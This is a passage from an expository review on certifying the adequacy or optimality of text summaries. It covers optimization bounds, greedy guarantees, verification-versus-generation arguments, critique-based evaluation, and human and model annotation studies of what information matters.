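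The summary is optimal, but this bound can't prove it, because it allows for a competing summary that contains everything in $S$ plus another 25 words. Zhang, Tang and Tang (2026) develop tighter bounds in *Data-dependent Evaluations for Budgeted Submodular Maximization*. One of their rules considers sentences in order of gain per word and caps the total credit for those considered so far at what they convey together. When computed from an empty summary, the simple bound counts A in both sentence 2 and sentence 5 and comes to 39. Their rule counts A only once, which lowers the bound to 37 and raises the guarantee for the same summary to 92%.

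### What greedy selection guarantees

A greedy method builds a summary by repeatedly adding the sentence with the largest gain. Suppose the limit is $k$ sentences, whatever their length. Then $\Delta(S)$ is at most $k$ times the largest single gain, so each greedy step closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap in value between the summary and the best one. After $k$ steps, the gap is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the best value. This fraction is always less than $1/e$, so the greedy summary achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best value. For four sentences, which Gillick and Favre give as typical of a 100-word news summary, the guarantee is 68%.

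Lin and Bilmes stress that the 63% guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the source. Tang and colleagues cite Feige's proof that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share for every maximum coverage problem unless P equals NP, meaning that every question in NP has a fast algorithm.

The argument fails when the limit is in words. Suppose the limit is 100 words and the source has a 100-word sentence worth 100 and a one-word sentence worth 2. A method that picks sentences by gain per word takes the one-word sentence first, leaving no room for the long one, and gets 2 out of a possible 100. Tang and colleagues give an example of this kind in which the method's share of the best possible value can be as small as we like. A greedy method that ignores length can also fail. In McDonald's example, the limit is 5 and the method takes an item of length 4 worth 3, leaving no room for the best selection,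 which is two shorter items worth 2 each.

The usual fix is to compare the greedy selection with the most valuable single sentence and keep the better of the two. Lin and Bilmes cite a guarantee of $1 - 1/\sqrt{e}$, about 39%, for a practical algorithm of this type, based on an argument by Khuller and colleagues. Khuller and colleagues assumed that if the finished selection uses at least half of the limit, the partial selection already did when the greedy method first rejected a sentence of the best summary for lack of space, which doesn't follow. Tang and colleagues gave a valid proof of the 39% and then raised the guarantee to 40.5%. According to Zhang and colleagues, later analyses place the exact figure between 42.7% and 42.945%. Slower algorithms restore the 63%, but their running time grows with the fourth power of the number of sentences.

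These percentages describe the worst case, and bounds for particular problems are usually much better. Tang and colleagues tested the modified greedy method on choosing whom to target in large social networks, and its solutions usually reached more than 90% of the calculated upper bound. Zhang and colleagues found that most solutions to coverage, advertising revenue and feature selection problems were within 10% of optimal. None of these tests involved summaries, but the bounds require only diminishing returns and a budget, so a checker could calculate them for the concept program too.

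### Exact solutions in seconds

Gillick and Favre solved the concept program exactly, using a free, general-purpose solver on an ordinary desktop computer. They ran it on 25 topics, each with at least 500 sentences of news. By their estimate, there are about 2.6 billion ways to choose four sentences from 500 for a 100-word summary, and $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ ways to choose ten for a 250-word summary. The solver found the optimal summary within a few seconds on average. Because it uses branch and bound, it also proved that each summary was optimal.

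McDonald's program was much slower on the same machine because it needs a variable for every pair of sentences. McDonald had already concluded from timings on up to 500 sentences that exact solution was practical only for small problems. Speed therefore depends heavily on the formulation and on the quality of the bound. Tang and colleagues solved artificial coverage problems, choosing up to ten of 100 objects to cover as many different words as possible. With a limit of five objects, an older branch-and-bound method took 6,808 seconds on average, while the same type of search with their tighter bound took 0.17 seconds. With a limit of ten, their method took 1.9 seconds and the older one couldn't finish within two hours.

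For sources of this size, then, worst-case hardness does not in practice prevent finding the best selection or proving that it is the best. Gillick and Favre had not tried much longer documents, which they expected might need approximate methods, but the bound above would still be available for those documents.

But the proofs only compare selections of existing sentences. In the example, a writer who condensed sentences 2 and 3 to fifteen words would also have room for sentence 5, for a total of 37. Proving that 34 is the highest total for a selection doesn't rule this out. Gillick and Favre added shortened versions of sentences to their program's candidates, but a person or a language model can also write sentences that aren't among the candidates.

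### Changing one weight

In the original example, with four separate facts and a limit of 25 words, the best selection was A, B and D. If D's importance were 1 instead of 3, perhaps because the reader already knows D, that selection would be worth only 23, and A and C, still worth 24, would be better.

The split and the two prices that proved A, B and D optimal now prove A and C optimal. Selections that include C are worth at most 24, as before, and those without it are worth at most 12 + 10 + 1 = 23. The earlier proof was valid for the weights it used, but it could not have revealed that D's weight was wrong. The best selection changes when D's importance falls below 2, so an error of little more than one unit in D's weight is enough to change it.

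Errors of this kind need not reduce the summary's value by much. The summary containing A, B and D is still worth 96% of the new best. More generally, suppose that every true weight is within 10% of the weight the solver used. The true value of the chosen summary is then at least 0.9 times its calculated value, and the true value of any rival is at most 1.1 times its calculated value. The chosen summary is therefore worth at least 0.9/1.1, or about 82%, of the true best.

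This reasoning doesn't help with a fact that has a weight of zero or isn't on the list. If the concepts taken from a medical consultation don't include the patient's allergy, omitting it doesn't lower a summary's score, and the proof of optimality still holds.

The weights in Gillick and Favre's experiments have this problem. Their concepts are pairs of adjacent words, weighted by the number of articles that contain them, and they discard pairs that appear in fewer than three articles. They justify using frequency with counts from an earlier evaluation set. Only 3% of the pairs found in a single article also appear in the human-written summaries, compared with 39% of the pairs found in six. But rare pairs far outnumber common ones. An average of 261 pairs per topic found in one to six articles also appear in the human summaries, and the three-article cutoff gives zero weight to the 204 of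 them found in only one or two.

Gillick and Favre acknowledge that word pairs are a limited way to represent concepts, and they call the choice of concepts and weights "both important and difficult". In *A Global Optimization Framework for Meeting Summarization*, Gillick, Riedhammer and colleagues instead use key phrases weighted by frequency. McDonald allows any relevance and redundancy scores and leaves it to experts in the subject to define them. Lin and Bilmes warn that their guarantee is useless if the objective doesn't suit the task.

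In experiments, a better objective value has not always meant a better summary. Summary quality is often measured with ROUGE, an automatic score based on the words and phrases a summary shares with summaries written by people. When Gillick and Favre replaced their exact method with a greedy one, ROUGE scores fell by 10%, so better optimization did help. But McDonald's exact method scored 34.6 for 100-word summaries, while an approximate method scored 34.8. McDonald's explanation is that important sentences about different things often share names, which the objective penalizes as redundancy. Because the exact method optimizes the objective more fully, this flawed penalty affects its summaries more.

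Gillick and Favre added shortened sentences while keeping all the originals available, so the best objective value could only rise or stay the same. But the summaries' Pyramid score, for which people check how many facts from human-written summaries a summary contains, fell from 0.345 to 0.323. About 60% of the summaries now contained ungrammatical sentences, and the judges tended not to give credit for facts in those sentences.

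### Deriving importance from the source and the reader

Instead of asking an expert for weights, *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization* tries to derive them. The theory describes a text by the share of its content that belongs to each semantic unit, a small piece of meaning. Write $P_S(u)$ for the share of unit $u$ in the summary, $P_D(u)$ for its share in the source, and $P_K(u)$ for its share in the reader's background knowledge. Three quantities then describe a summary:

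$$\text{Red}(S) = \sum_u P_S(u)\log P_S(u), \qquad \text{Rel}(S,D) = \sum_u P_S(u)\log P_D(u), \qquad \text{Inf}(S,K) = -\sum_u P_S(u)\log P_K(u).$$

Redundancy is high when most of the summary's words cover a few units. Relevance is high when the summary concentrates on units that are prominent in the source. Informativeness is high when the summary concentrates on units that are rare in what the reader already knows.

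The importance of a unit should therefore increase with its share in the source and decrease with its share in the reader's knowledge. With two further conditions, one on how these effects combine and one requiring the importance of all units to add up to 1, the paper proves that importance must have the form

$$I(u) = \frac{1}{C}\cdot\frac{P_D(u)^{\alpha}}{P_K(u)^{\beta}},$$

where $C$ makes the total equal 1, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two effects. The score of a summary measures how closely its shares match these importances. Apart from a constant, it equals

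$$-\text{Red}(S) + \alpha\,\text{Rel}(S,D) + \beta\,\text{Inf}(S,K).$$

With the constant included, the score is at most zero, and it equals zero only for a perfect match, so a summary that scored zero would be provably optimal. But a short text can rarely match exactly, and a checker can't tell from a score below zero alone whether some other summary comes closer.

The weights still depend on choices that the theory doesn't specify. Suppose a source has two units, with shares of 60% and 40%, and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1. For a reader who knows equally much about both units, their importances are 0.6 and 0.4. For a reader whose background knowledge is 75% about the first unit and 25% about the second, the ratios are 0.6/0.75 = 0.8 and 0.4/0.25 = 1.6, so the importances become 1/3 and 2/3, which reverses the order. Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the effect of background knowledge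 and restores the original order.

Someone therefore has to choose the semantic units, describe what the reader knows, and set $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The paper's experiments use single words as units and set both parameters to 1. For general summaries, they represent the reader's knowledge as spread evenly over all the words. For update summaries, which are for readers who have already seen earlier articles, they use the word frequencies in those articles. The resulting scores correlated with human Pyramid scores at 0.294 for general summaries and 0.211 for update summaries, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These modest correlations may be due as much to the crude units as to the formula, since the experiments test both together.

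## Conceptual arguments: is an adequate summary an optimal one?

The formal models treat the best summary as the one that conveys the most importance within the limit. An editor who calls a summary adequate may not be claiming that much. The claim could have at least four meanings:

- Best possible: no faithful summary within the limit would serve the reader better.
- No bad trade: nothing left out matters more than something kept.
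- Good enough: the summary contains every item on a required list.
- No defined objective: the editor is making a judgement for which nobody has a scoring function.

Each meaning calls for a different check, and a summary can pass one and fail another.

### The best possible summary

Defining "adequate" as "best possible" is stricter than ordinary usage. In the four-fact example with a limit of 25 words, A and C are together worth 24, while the best selection, A, B and D, is worth 25. Few readers would call a summary inadequate for falling 4% short.

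An editor could instead require 90% of the best possible value. This is still a claim about every competing summary, but one price can be enough to confirm it, as the 92% guarantee for A and C showed.

Adequacy could be defined by a fixed score, such as 20, without comparing a summary to its rivals. But no 10-word summary of this source can score 20, because the best one contains only A and is worth 12. With 40 words, all four facts fit and are worth 37, so 20 is a low standard. To set a sensible score, the editor needs a rough idea of how high the best summary could score.

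### No bad trade

Readers often complain by proposing an exchange, such as dropping a remark about the weather to make room for the deadline. A summary makes no bad trade if every such complaint fails. A and C pass this test, because they are worth 12 each, while the omitted facts are worth 10 and 3. Carrying out the exchanges confirms it:

| Change to A and C | Result | Words | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
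| None | A, C | 25 | 24 |
| Replace A with B | B, C | 25 | 22 |
| Replace A with D | C, D | 20 | 15 |
| Replace C with B | A, B | 20 | 22 |
| Replace C with D | A, D | 15 | 15 |
| Add B | A, B, C | 35 | over the limit |
| Add D | A, C, D | 30 | over the limit |

Yet A, B and D are worth more than A and C. Together, B and D take the same 15 words as C and are worth 13 instead of 12. An editor limited to one-for-one exchanges can't replace C with both.

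Taken literally, the no-bad-trade condition rejects even the best summary, A, B and D, because it leaves out C, which matters four times as much as D. But replacing D with C would take 35 words, which is too many, so a sensible version of the test should cover only exchanges that fit. Every optimal summary passes that version, since an exchange that fitted and raised the value would produce a better summary. The summary containing A and C also passes but isn't optimal, so the test is weaker than optimality.

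The difference can be large. Suppose one fact fills the 25-word limit and is worth 5, while five other facts take 5 words each and are worth 4 each. No one-for-one exchange can improve a summary with only the long fact, but replacing that fact with all five short ones would raise the summary's value from 5 to 20. The two readings agree if all facts are equally long and their values add up. Then a full summary that no one-for-one exchange can improve contains the most important facts, and no other selection is worth more.

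This reading is attractive because it leaves the checker little to do. If the summary contains ten of forty facts, the checker considers 300 one-for-one exchanges and 30 possible additions, rather than about a trillion selections. Exchanging two facts for two others adds 19,575 more options, and allowing exchanges of every size makes the full search necessary again.

The checker also needs only the length of each fact and a ranking of the facts by importance. Knowing that A and C matter more than B, and B more than D, is enough to reject every exchange in the table. But a ranking isn't enough to compare a summary containing A and C with one containing A, B and D, because that depends on whether B and D together matter more than C.

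### Everything on a required list

A hospital might require every discharge summary to give the diagnosis, any new medicine and the date of the next appointment. Checking a summary against such a list is a feasibility check, since the checker doesn't have to compare it with other possible summaries.

The verdict then depends on the list. With a 25-word limit, if the list contains A and C, the summary with A and C passes and the one with A, B and D fails. If the list contains A and B, the results are reversed, although the importance weights are the same. If the list contains A, B and C, no summary can pass, because those facts take 35 words. Someone then has to decide which item to drop, which is the original optimization problem.

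Whoever writes the list therefore decides what matters, and any mistake in it affects every summary checked against it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about answer keys, scoring rubrics and software tests, which define "correct" for everything that relies on them.

Their measurements also suggest that writing such a list is the harder task, at least for language models working in a single attempt. The models were better at judging whether individual items belonged to a set than at writing out the whole set, unless they could restate a short rule from the instructions. A checker can apply a rule of this kind, such as "every change of medication", to the source, but "whatever the family doctor needs to know" isn't one because it leaves the choice of facts open.

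### No defined objective

To make a list, a ranking or a set of weights, someone must be able to say what matters. A discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), a post on the online forum LessWrong, considers a case where nobody can. In the post, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the view, which he attributes to Paul Christiano, that checking solutions is generally easy.

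One commenter imagines a shopper who wants the refrigerator that is best according to the shopper's own long-term values. Placing this problem in NP would require a formal test that a refrigerator can pass only if it is the best. The commenter has no idea how to write such a test, even with a perfect simulation of the shopper. What shoppers say they value and what they choose may both differ from their long-term values. A mathematical proof that one refrigerator is best wouldn't help, because the shopper couldn't tell whether its assumptions about those values were correct. The commenter concludes that the problem is "decidedly not in NP".

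Another commenter agrees that the shopper can't verify the choice but objects to the classification. Complexity theory applies to formally stated questions, such as counting the ways to make a logical formula true. Researchers believe that question lies outside NP, but anyone can describe a slow method for answering it, whereas nobody can describe even a slow method for choosing the best refrigerator. If someone wrote down a scoring function that a computer could evaluate quickly, the shopper could easily solve the problem by scoring each refrigerator and buying the one with the highest score.

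The second commenter is right that calling adequacy a coNP property makes sense only after someone has defined an objective. But a scoring function would help the shopper more than it would help someone checking a summary, because a shop has a limited stock of refrigerators and a source has far too many possible summaries to score one by one. An editor who only wants the best of three drafts can score all three, though the scores won't show whether a better summary could be written.

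A reader can still compare some summaries without a complete objective. Suppose the limit is 20 words and the reader can't give weights but is sure that A matters more than D. The reader can reject a summary containing B and D, because one containing A and B also fits and is better under any weights that put A above D. Partial knowledge can therefore show that a summary isn't the best, but it may leave several summaries that the reader can't rank.

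Another comment in the same discussion questions whether the shopper needs the best refrigerator. Buyers have much less time than a full evaluation would take, and they can be satisfied with a product that improves their lives even if further research would reveal a better one. This is a reasonable defence of "good enough", but Wentworth expects most household goods to have flaws that buyers don't notice because they don't know what to look for. Similarly, a reader who has only the summary may not know what the source contained, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that the summary is adequate.

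### Asking for something easier to check

Wentworth had made a more general argument in an earlier post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. The belief that checking is easier than producing comes largely from problems in NP, but NP is by definition the class whose solutions are easy to check. Wentworth's example from outside NP is writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is trivial to do, but no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

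A reply under the post uses a simpler example. Anyone can make a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making it twelve inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches is hard to check, but the checker can ask for a taller one. Likewise, someone who receives a program that might not halt can send it back and ask for one that obviously does.

The reply was that this strategy works poorly against an adversary, who will look for a bad solution that seems obviously good. The defender of the sand pile answered that someone else could then point out the flaw, and that a correct claim about a flaw is usually easy to verify. Their evidence was entries from a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour, whose tricks laypeople could recognize fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. Another participant objected that it is much harder to verify that no flaws remain. Finding and fixing one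 flaw after another does not by itself give the user reason to trust the result.

The sand-pile reply works when the producer can exceed the requirement by a clear margin. For example, someone checking a summary against a required list can ask for a version with each item under its own heading. The reply doesn't work for checking whether a summary is optimal, because no summary can be better than optimal.

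The producer could instead supply a certificate. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, notes that this is possible for linear programs and for convex optimization problems more generally. For these problems, a checker can reasonably send back any answer that comes without a certificate.

If the weights and the candidate facts are agreed on, a checker can ask for a certificate for a summary too. Without that agreement, the checker can keep asking for a better summary and recognize each improvement, but not know when to stop. Similarly, each record tour of the 85,900 cities improved on the last without showing whether a shorter one existed.

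### Why a perfect judge of single facts can miss an omission

A reviewer who correctly judges every fact they think to ask about may still be unable to certify that nothing is missing. Chen and colleagues prove this for lists that define what counts as correct, such as answer keys. Their argument also applies to summaries if each fact in the source is either required or not.

Let $V$ be the set of all facts that a summary might contain, $R$ the set it should contain and $S$ the set it does contain. The reviewer can name any fact in $V$ and learn, without error, whether it is in $R$. But the reviewer has fewer questions than there are facts outside $S$, and no coverage certificate, which is separate information about $R$, such as how many facts it contains. Then:

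1. For any fact in $S$ that doesn't belong there, one question is enough to expose it.
2. No series of questions can certify that $S$ contains every fact in $R$.

The first statement holds because the fact is in the summary, where the reviewer can see it and ask about it.

To prove the second, suppose that nothing is missing and that the reviewer, after some questions, correctly declares the summary complete. There are too few questions to cover every fact outside $S$, so the reviewer never asked about at least one such fact, $z$. Now suppose instead that the required set is $R$ together with $z$. The two required sets differ only in $z$, so every question the reviewer asked has the same answer in both cases. Even if each question depends on earlier answers, the reviewer would ask the same questions and reach the same verdict. In the second case that verdict is wrong, because $z$ is required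 and missing. Any reviewer who would approve the complete summary would therefore also approve an incomplete one.

Suppose a summary includes ten of forty facts. If we ask about 29 of the other thirty and each answer is "not required", the last fact could still be required. The answers are still evidence, though. If exactly one required fact is missing and it is equally likely to be any of the thirty, asking about 29 at random will miss it only one time in thirty. Chen and colleagues likewise say that their result rules out certifying that nothing is missing, but that reviewers can still notice omissions.

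With a coverage certificate, a reviewer can confirm that nothing is missing without searching the facts left out of the summary. If the reviewer knows that exactly ten facts are required, and the ten facts in the summary are all required, then none of the other thirty can be. The number works like a dual bound. If only nine of the ten are required, the reviewer knows that a fact is missing but still has to find it. Chen and colleagues point out that such certificates are unavailable when the required set is what someone is trying to work out.

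The result also explains why some reviews make a text more accurate but not more complete. If reviewers only delete what they can show to be wrong, the share of correct content rises, but every omission remains. Reviewers can also suggest additions, at the risk of introducing new errors.

The proof assumes that a fact's place in the summary doesn't depend on the other facts. A length limit can make this false, as the four-fact example shows:

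| Word limit | Best selection | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | A, B | 22 |
| 25 | A, B, D | 25 |
| 30 | A, C, D | 27 |
| 35 | A, B, C | 34 |

B belongs in the best summary at 20, 25, and 35 words, but not at 30. The reviewer would already have to know the best selection to judge correctly whether B belongs. The theorem therefore fits the required-list reading more naturally than the best-possible reading, where even a perfect test of single facts requires someone to have solved the optimization problem.

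### With the source at hand

A reviewer who has the source may no longer run out of questions. If the source contains forty facts and the summary includes ten, the reviewer can list all forty and ask about the other thirty. If the list is complete and the test is perfect, this can certify that nothing needed is missing. The work grows in proportion to the number of facts, so it is far less than checking every possible selection of them.

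But the reviewer has to know that the list is complete, and some facts don't appear in any one sentence. A transcript may mention a new medicine near the beginning and a rash near the end, and the important fact may be that the rash began the day after the first dose. A list made sentence by sentence could include both statements and still miss the connection. Forty statements form 780 pairs to check for connections, and some connections involve more than two statements.

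A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* points out that checking an exhaustive list is never much harder than producing one, because a checker can produce a second list and compare the two. Checking a summary this way means going through the whole source again. This works only if the checker has a reliable method for finding every fact. If both lists come from people or models that overlook the same connections, the lists can match and both be incomplete.

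Even with a complete list, the reviewer still has to decide whether an omitted detail, such as the date of a previous operation, matters more to the reader than something the summary keeps.

A reviewer who can see every candidate may still miss an omission. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a language model saw all the candidates and the rule for choosing among them, but it did not reliably detect omissions more often than it falsely reported them in complete lists. The theorem doesn't explain this failure, because the model could in principle have checked every candidate.

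### Critiques and the level above NP

Another approach is to call a summary adequate if nobody can make a valid criticism of it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to write such criticisms. An appendix compares the help these criticisms give evaluators with complexity classes.

Some omissions are easy to confirm. In one example, a model asked to summarize the setting of a story about a king answers that it is a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. The story ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve", so a reader who knows the game can quickly confirm the criticism, even if they had missed the clue.

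In the analogy, a human evaluator is like a computer restricted to polynomial time, while the model has unlimited computing power. If the human demonstrates answers for the model to imitate, the pair can solve only problems the human can solve alone. If the model proposes answers and the human only checks them, the pair can solve problems in NP and coNP.

The polynomial hierarchy extends these classes by alternating "there is" with "for every". One level above NP, the standard question has the form

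$$\exists a\;\forall c\;\neg K(a,c),$$

where $a$ is an answer, $c$ is a possible critique, and $K(a,c)$ means that the human recognizes $c$ as a valid critique of $a$. The question is whether there is an answer with no recognizable valid critique. Answers and critiques must be short, and the human must be able to test each pair quickly.

Asking whether any such answer exists adds the extra level. The claim that a given summary has no valid critique contains only the "for every", so it has a coNP form, like a claim of optimality.

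Whether any summary is free of valid critiques depends on what counts as valid. If "this summary omits a fact worth 10 or more" is always a valid critique, it applies to every 25-word summary of the four facts, because A, B and C are each worth at least 10 and together take 35 words. If a valid critique must instead present a better summary that fits the limit, at least one summary has no valid critique, because a finite set of candidates has at least one best member.

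An editor may also reply to a reader who objects that B is missing by saying that including it would mean dropping C. Saunders and colleagues associate such critiques of critiques with the next level of the hierarchy, where the human judges the replies. They place repeated editing by humans at the bottom level. In that method, people improve an answer until they see nothing more to improve, so the result depends on what they can find for themselves.

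The analogy assumes an ideal model and an ideal evaluator. A model with unlimited computing power finds a valid critique whenever one exists, but a real model may miss it, and a real evaluator may reject a good critique or accept a bad one. Saunders and colleagues also note that a model may detect a flaw it can't explain, and such a flaw would not yield a recognizable critique.

The formula also replaces the missing objective with $K$, the evaluator's judgement of critiques. This allows the comparison with complexity classes only if that judgement is stable. If two evaluators disagree about whether an omission matters, the same summary may have a valid critique for one and none for the other.

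### When nobody finds a better summary

If the weights are agreed, a claim that a summary is optimal can be refuted by producing a better one that also fits. A rival's failure to produce one is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, because a better summary may still exist.

Let $p$ be the probability, before the challenge, that a better summary exists, and let $r$ be the probability that the rival finds one if it does. Assume that the checker recognizes and rejects false improvements. If the rival fails, the probability that a better summary exists becomes

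$$\frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 50%. If a rival who finds improvements 10% of the time fails, $p$ falls only to about 47%. If a rival who finds them 90% of the time fails, it falls to about 9%. Ten failures by weak rivals would reduce $p$ to about 26% if their searches were independent, but by much less if the rivals tended to overlook the same facts.

Commenters on Wentworth's post have a similar disagreement about flaws that are hard to recognize. One argues that the lack of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare, because people would usually fail to notice them. Someone replies by suggesting they look at cases where the truth can be checked. For example, if two people disagree about whether software has a security flaw, one of them can settle the matter by demonstrating an attack.

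For summaries, the corresponding test is to give a rival a summary with a known improvement and see whether the rival finds it. The result may apply only to improvements of the same kind. A rival who is good at spotting when an omitted fact should replace a less important one could do well on many such tests. Given A and C at 25 words, that rival would miss the only improvement, which is to replace one fact with two.

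## Human annotation studies: do people agree on what matters?

When the importance weights are known, a checker can often prove that no better selection of facts exists. For a real document, someone has to supply those weights. Researchers have asked people what is important and looked at what people keep when they write summaries.

*The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) cites earlier findings that different people choose different sentences for a summary, and that the same person may choose differently on another day. Yet in the early 2000s the main public evaluation of summarization systems compared each summary with only one human summary. By that measure, some human summaries scored as low as 0.1 out of 1, while some machine summaries scored as high as 0.5.

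### Weights from what people write

In 2004, Nenkova and Passonneau, in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, proposed the Pyramid method, which derives weights from several human summaries instead of asking for opinions about importance:

1. Several people summarize the same source.
2. Annotators divide these reference summaries into content units, which are pieces of meaning no longer than a clause.
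3. Each unit's weight is the number of reference summaries that contain it.
4. Annotators find the units in the summary they are testing and add up the weights. A unit that appears in no reference summary counts as zero.
5. They divide this total by the highest total possible with the same number of units.

In one set of four summaries about the Lockerbie bombing, all four mention that two Libyans were accused, so that unit has a weight of 4. Three date the indictment to 1991, so the date has a weight of 3.

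Now suppose the available units have weights of 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1, and a summary contains the units weighted 4, 2 and 1. The best three units have weights of 4, 3 and 3, so the score is

$$\frac{4 + 2 + 1}{4 + 3 + 3} = \frac{7}{10}.$$

The denominator is the value of an optimal summary, which the method constructs to score the real one. The scorer can build this summary without a search by taking the units with the highest weights, because every unit counts as equally long and a summary's value is the sum of its units' weights.

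Many different summaries can be optimal. If two units have a weight of 4 and four have a weight of 3, six different four-unit summaries all get full marks. The method allows for some disagreement between writers because it doesn't require a summary to match any particular reference.

The original score does not penalize brevity, so a summary with only the unit weighted 4 scores 4/4. Nenkova and colleagues later introduced a version that divides by the highest total weight possible with the average number of units in the reference summaries. If that average is three, the one-unit summary scores 4/10. But a summary with the units weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1 scores 10/10, although it omits a unit weighted 3 and includes less important ones.

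### More references, different weights

The weights depend on who happened to write the reference summaries. Suppose half of all potential writers would include a certain fact. With three independently chosen writers, there is a one-in-eight chance that all of them include it and the same chance that none does. Two equally popular facts could therefore receive weights of 3 and 0.

Nenkova and Passonneau scored four human summaries of news about Philippine Airlines, first using the other three as references and then using nine:

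| Summary | Score with three references | Score with nine references |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| H | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| I | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| J | 0.43 | 0.63 |

The additional references completely reversed the ranking. Summary A omits four facts that many of the nine writers included, such as the airline's failed negotiations with Cathay Pacific and the agreement President Estrada brokered to end a strike. These facts had low weights with only three references.

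Across three sets of news articles, scores based on a single reference summary could vary by as much as 0.5, depending on which summary was used. Nenkova and Passonneau also estimated how often a small set of references misjudges a pair of summaries, for example by treating equally good ones as different. The error rate fell from 35% with one reference to 14% with four and 10% with five. They concluded that four or five references offer a good balance between stable scores and annotation work.

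These error rates treat the scores based on nine references as correct. The smaller sets are drawn from the same nine summaries, so their scores necessarily approach the nine-reference scores as the sets grow. The experiment shows how many writers are needed to approximate this group's consensus, but a group with different interests might have a different consensus.

The list of units also keeps growing as more summaries are added. Four 100-word summaries contained about 34 to 40 distinct units, and ten contained about 60. In an earlier study by van Halteren and Teufel, 50 summaries of one 600-word document produced 256 units. Most late additions have low weights and barely affect the scores, but a fact has zero weight until some writer mentions it.

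Nenkova and Passonneau argue that a text's content has no single correct representation, because summarizers differ in their knowledge and goals, and that a pyramid represents a consensus among its writers. They do not claim to have found the true importance of each fact. Nenkova and colleagues acknowledge that counting every writer equally assumes they are all equally good at summarizing.

### Agreement on importance and on faithfulness

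Raw percentages can make agreement look better than it is. If two people independently mark 90% of statements as unimportant, they will agree on 82% of statements by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Zeldes, Conhaim and Levine (2026), in *Not Worth Mentioning?*, provide evidence on whether a summary mentions a statement and whether the statement is worth mentioning. They used 32 English texts from 16 genres, each with five human-written summaries that followed common guidelines. Annotators went through 3,779 statements, mostly single clauses, and marked which ones each summary mentioned. They agreed on 93% of the decisions, but chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement, so agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was 0.65. Kappa rose to 0.84 when the comparison left out loose matches and treated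 repeated statements as interchangeable.

The summary writers agreed less about what to include. Of the statements that appeared in at least one of the five summaries, the largest group appeared in only one. Most of the people and things mentioned in a text appeared in none of its summaries, but the next largest group appeared in all five. Writers seem to agree fairly well on who or what a text is about, but much less on what to say about them.

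To measure faithfulness, *Averaging Bias* (2026) had one annotator judge whether the source supported each of 492 summary sentences. The most accurate LLM judge disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of the sentences, depending on the dataset. This measures agreement between a model and one person, so it can't be compared directly with agreement among summary writers.

Comparing agreement on two qualities can mislead even when the same people rate both. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), people rated answers from a question-answering system. Krippendorff's alpha, for which 0 and 1 mean the same as they do for kappa, was 0.50 for relevance but only 0.01 for faithfulness. The average faithfulness rating was 4.78 out of 5, and when nearly every answer gets top marks, a few small differences are enough to bring alpha close to zero. The low alpha therefore doesn't mean that the raters had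 conflicting ideas of faithfulness.

Agreement on coverage can also be high. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), raters assessed summaries of product reviews on seven qualities and agreed most on faithfulness and coverage of the product's main aspects. They could check coverage by comparing the summary with the reviews and those aspects. In *MAPLE* (2026), annotators selected the sentences relevant to each of 16 named aspects of medical trials. The average kappa was 0.80. It was at least 0.93 for funding, registration and blinding, but only 0.44 for the comparator, the treatment that a trial compares with the new one. Cases where both annotators found nothing for an aspect counted as perfect agreement, which may have raised the figures.

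In these results, agreement seems to depend more on how much a question leaves open than on whether it concerns faithfulness or coverage. Annotators asked "Which sentence names the funder?" know what to look for, while those asked "What belongs in the summary?" have to decide that themselves.

### What models keep when space runs out

Language models now write many summaries, so what they treat as important matters too. Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, inferred this from what models leave out as the word limit shrinks. They had 13 models summarize documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. GPT-4o then generated questions that summaries of this kind typically answer, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?"

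For each document, another model answered the questions from the full text and split each answer into separate claims. A question's score is the share of these claims that the summary supports. If the score stays high in very short summaries, the summarizing model treats that information as important. In summaries of medical trials, the focus of the study appeared even at 10 words, but statistical significance appeared mainly at 100 words or more.

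When one model summarized the same documents repeatedly, its choice of claims was fairly consistent, with an alpha of about 0.80 for medical trials and 0.75 for the other kinds of document. Models from the same family did not consistently agree more with each other than with models from other families, which suggests that the shared preferences aren't specific to one developer. Trienes and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.98 between repeated runs when they average each question's score over all documents, but this is weaker evidence of consistency than it appears because a baseline that picks text at random reaches 0.92.

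To compare the models with people, 18 experts rated the importance of each question from 1 to 5. The models' summaries correlated with these ratings at 0.24 on average, barely above the random baseline's 0.22, though the best model reached 0.35. When the models rated the questions directly, their ratings correlated on average at 0.32 with the experts' ratings and at only 0.33 with their own summaries. A model's direct ratings are therefore an unreliable guide to what its summaries will include. These ratings also varied between runs, correlating at 0.45 on average.

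The experts did not agree closely with one another either:

| Documents | Correlation between experts | Correlation between GPT-4o's direct ratings and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcripts | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Abstracts of medical trials | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Related work in computational linguistics | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Discussion sections in astrophysics | 0.16 | 0.44 |

In all four fields, GPT-4o's ratings agreed with the experts' ratings more than the experts agreed with each other. This is possible if its ratings are close to an average opinion while individual experts depart from that average in different directions. Disagreement among people therefore partly explains the weak match between models and people. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the stronger ones usually did better at direct rating, so current models may do better, although disagreement among people limits how closely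 any model can match them.

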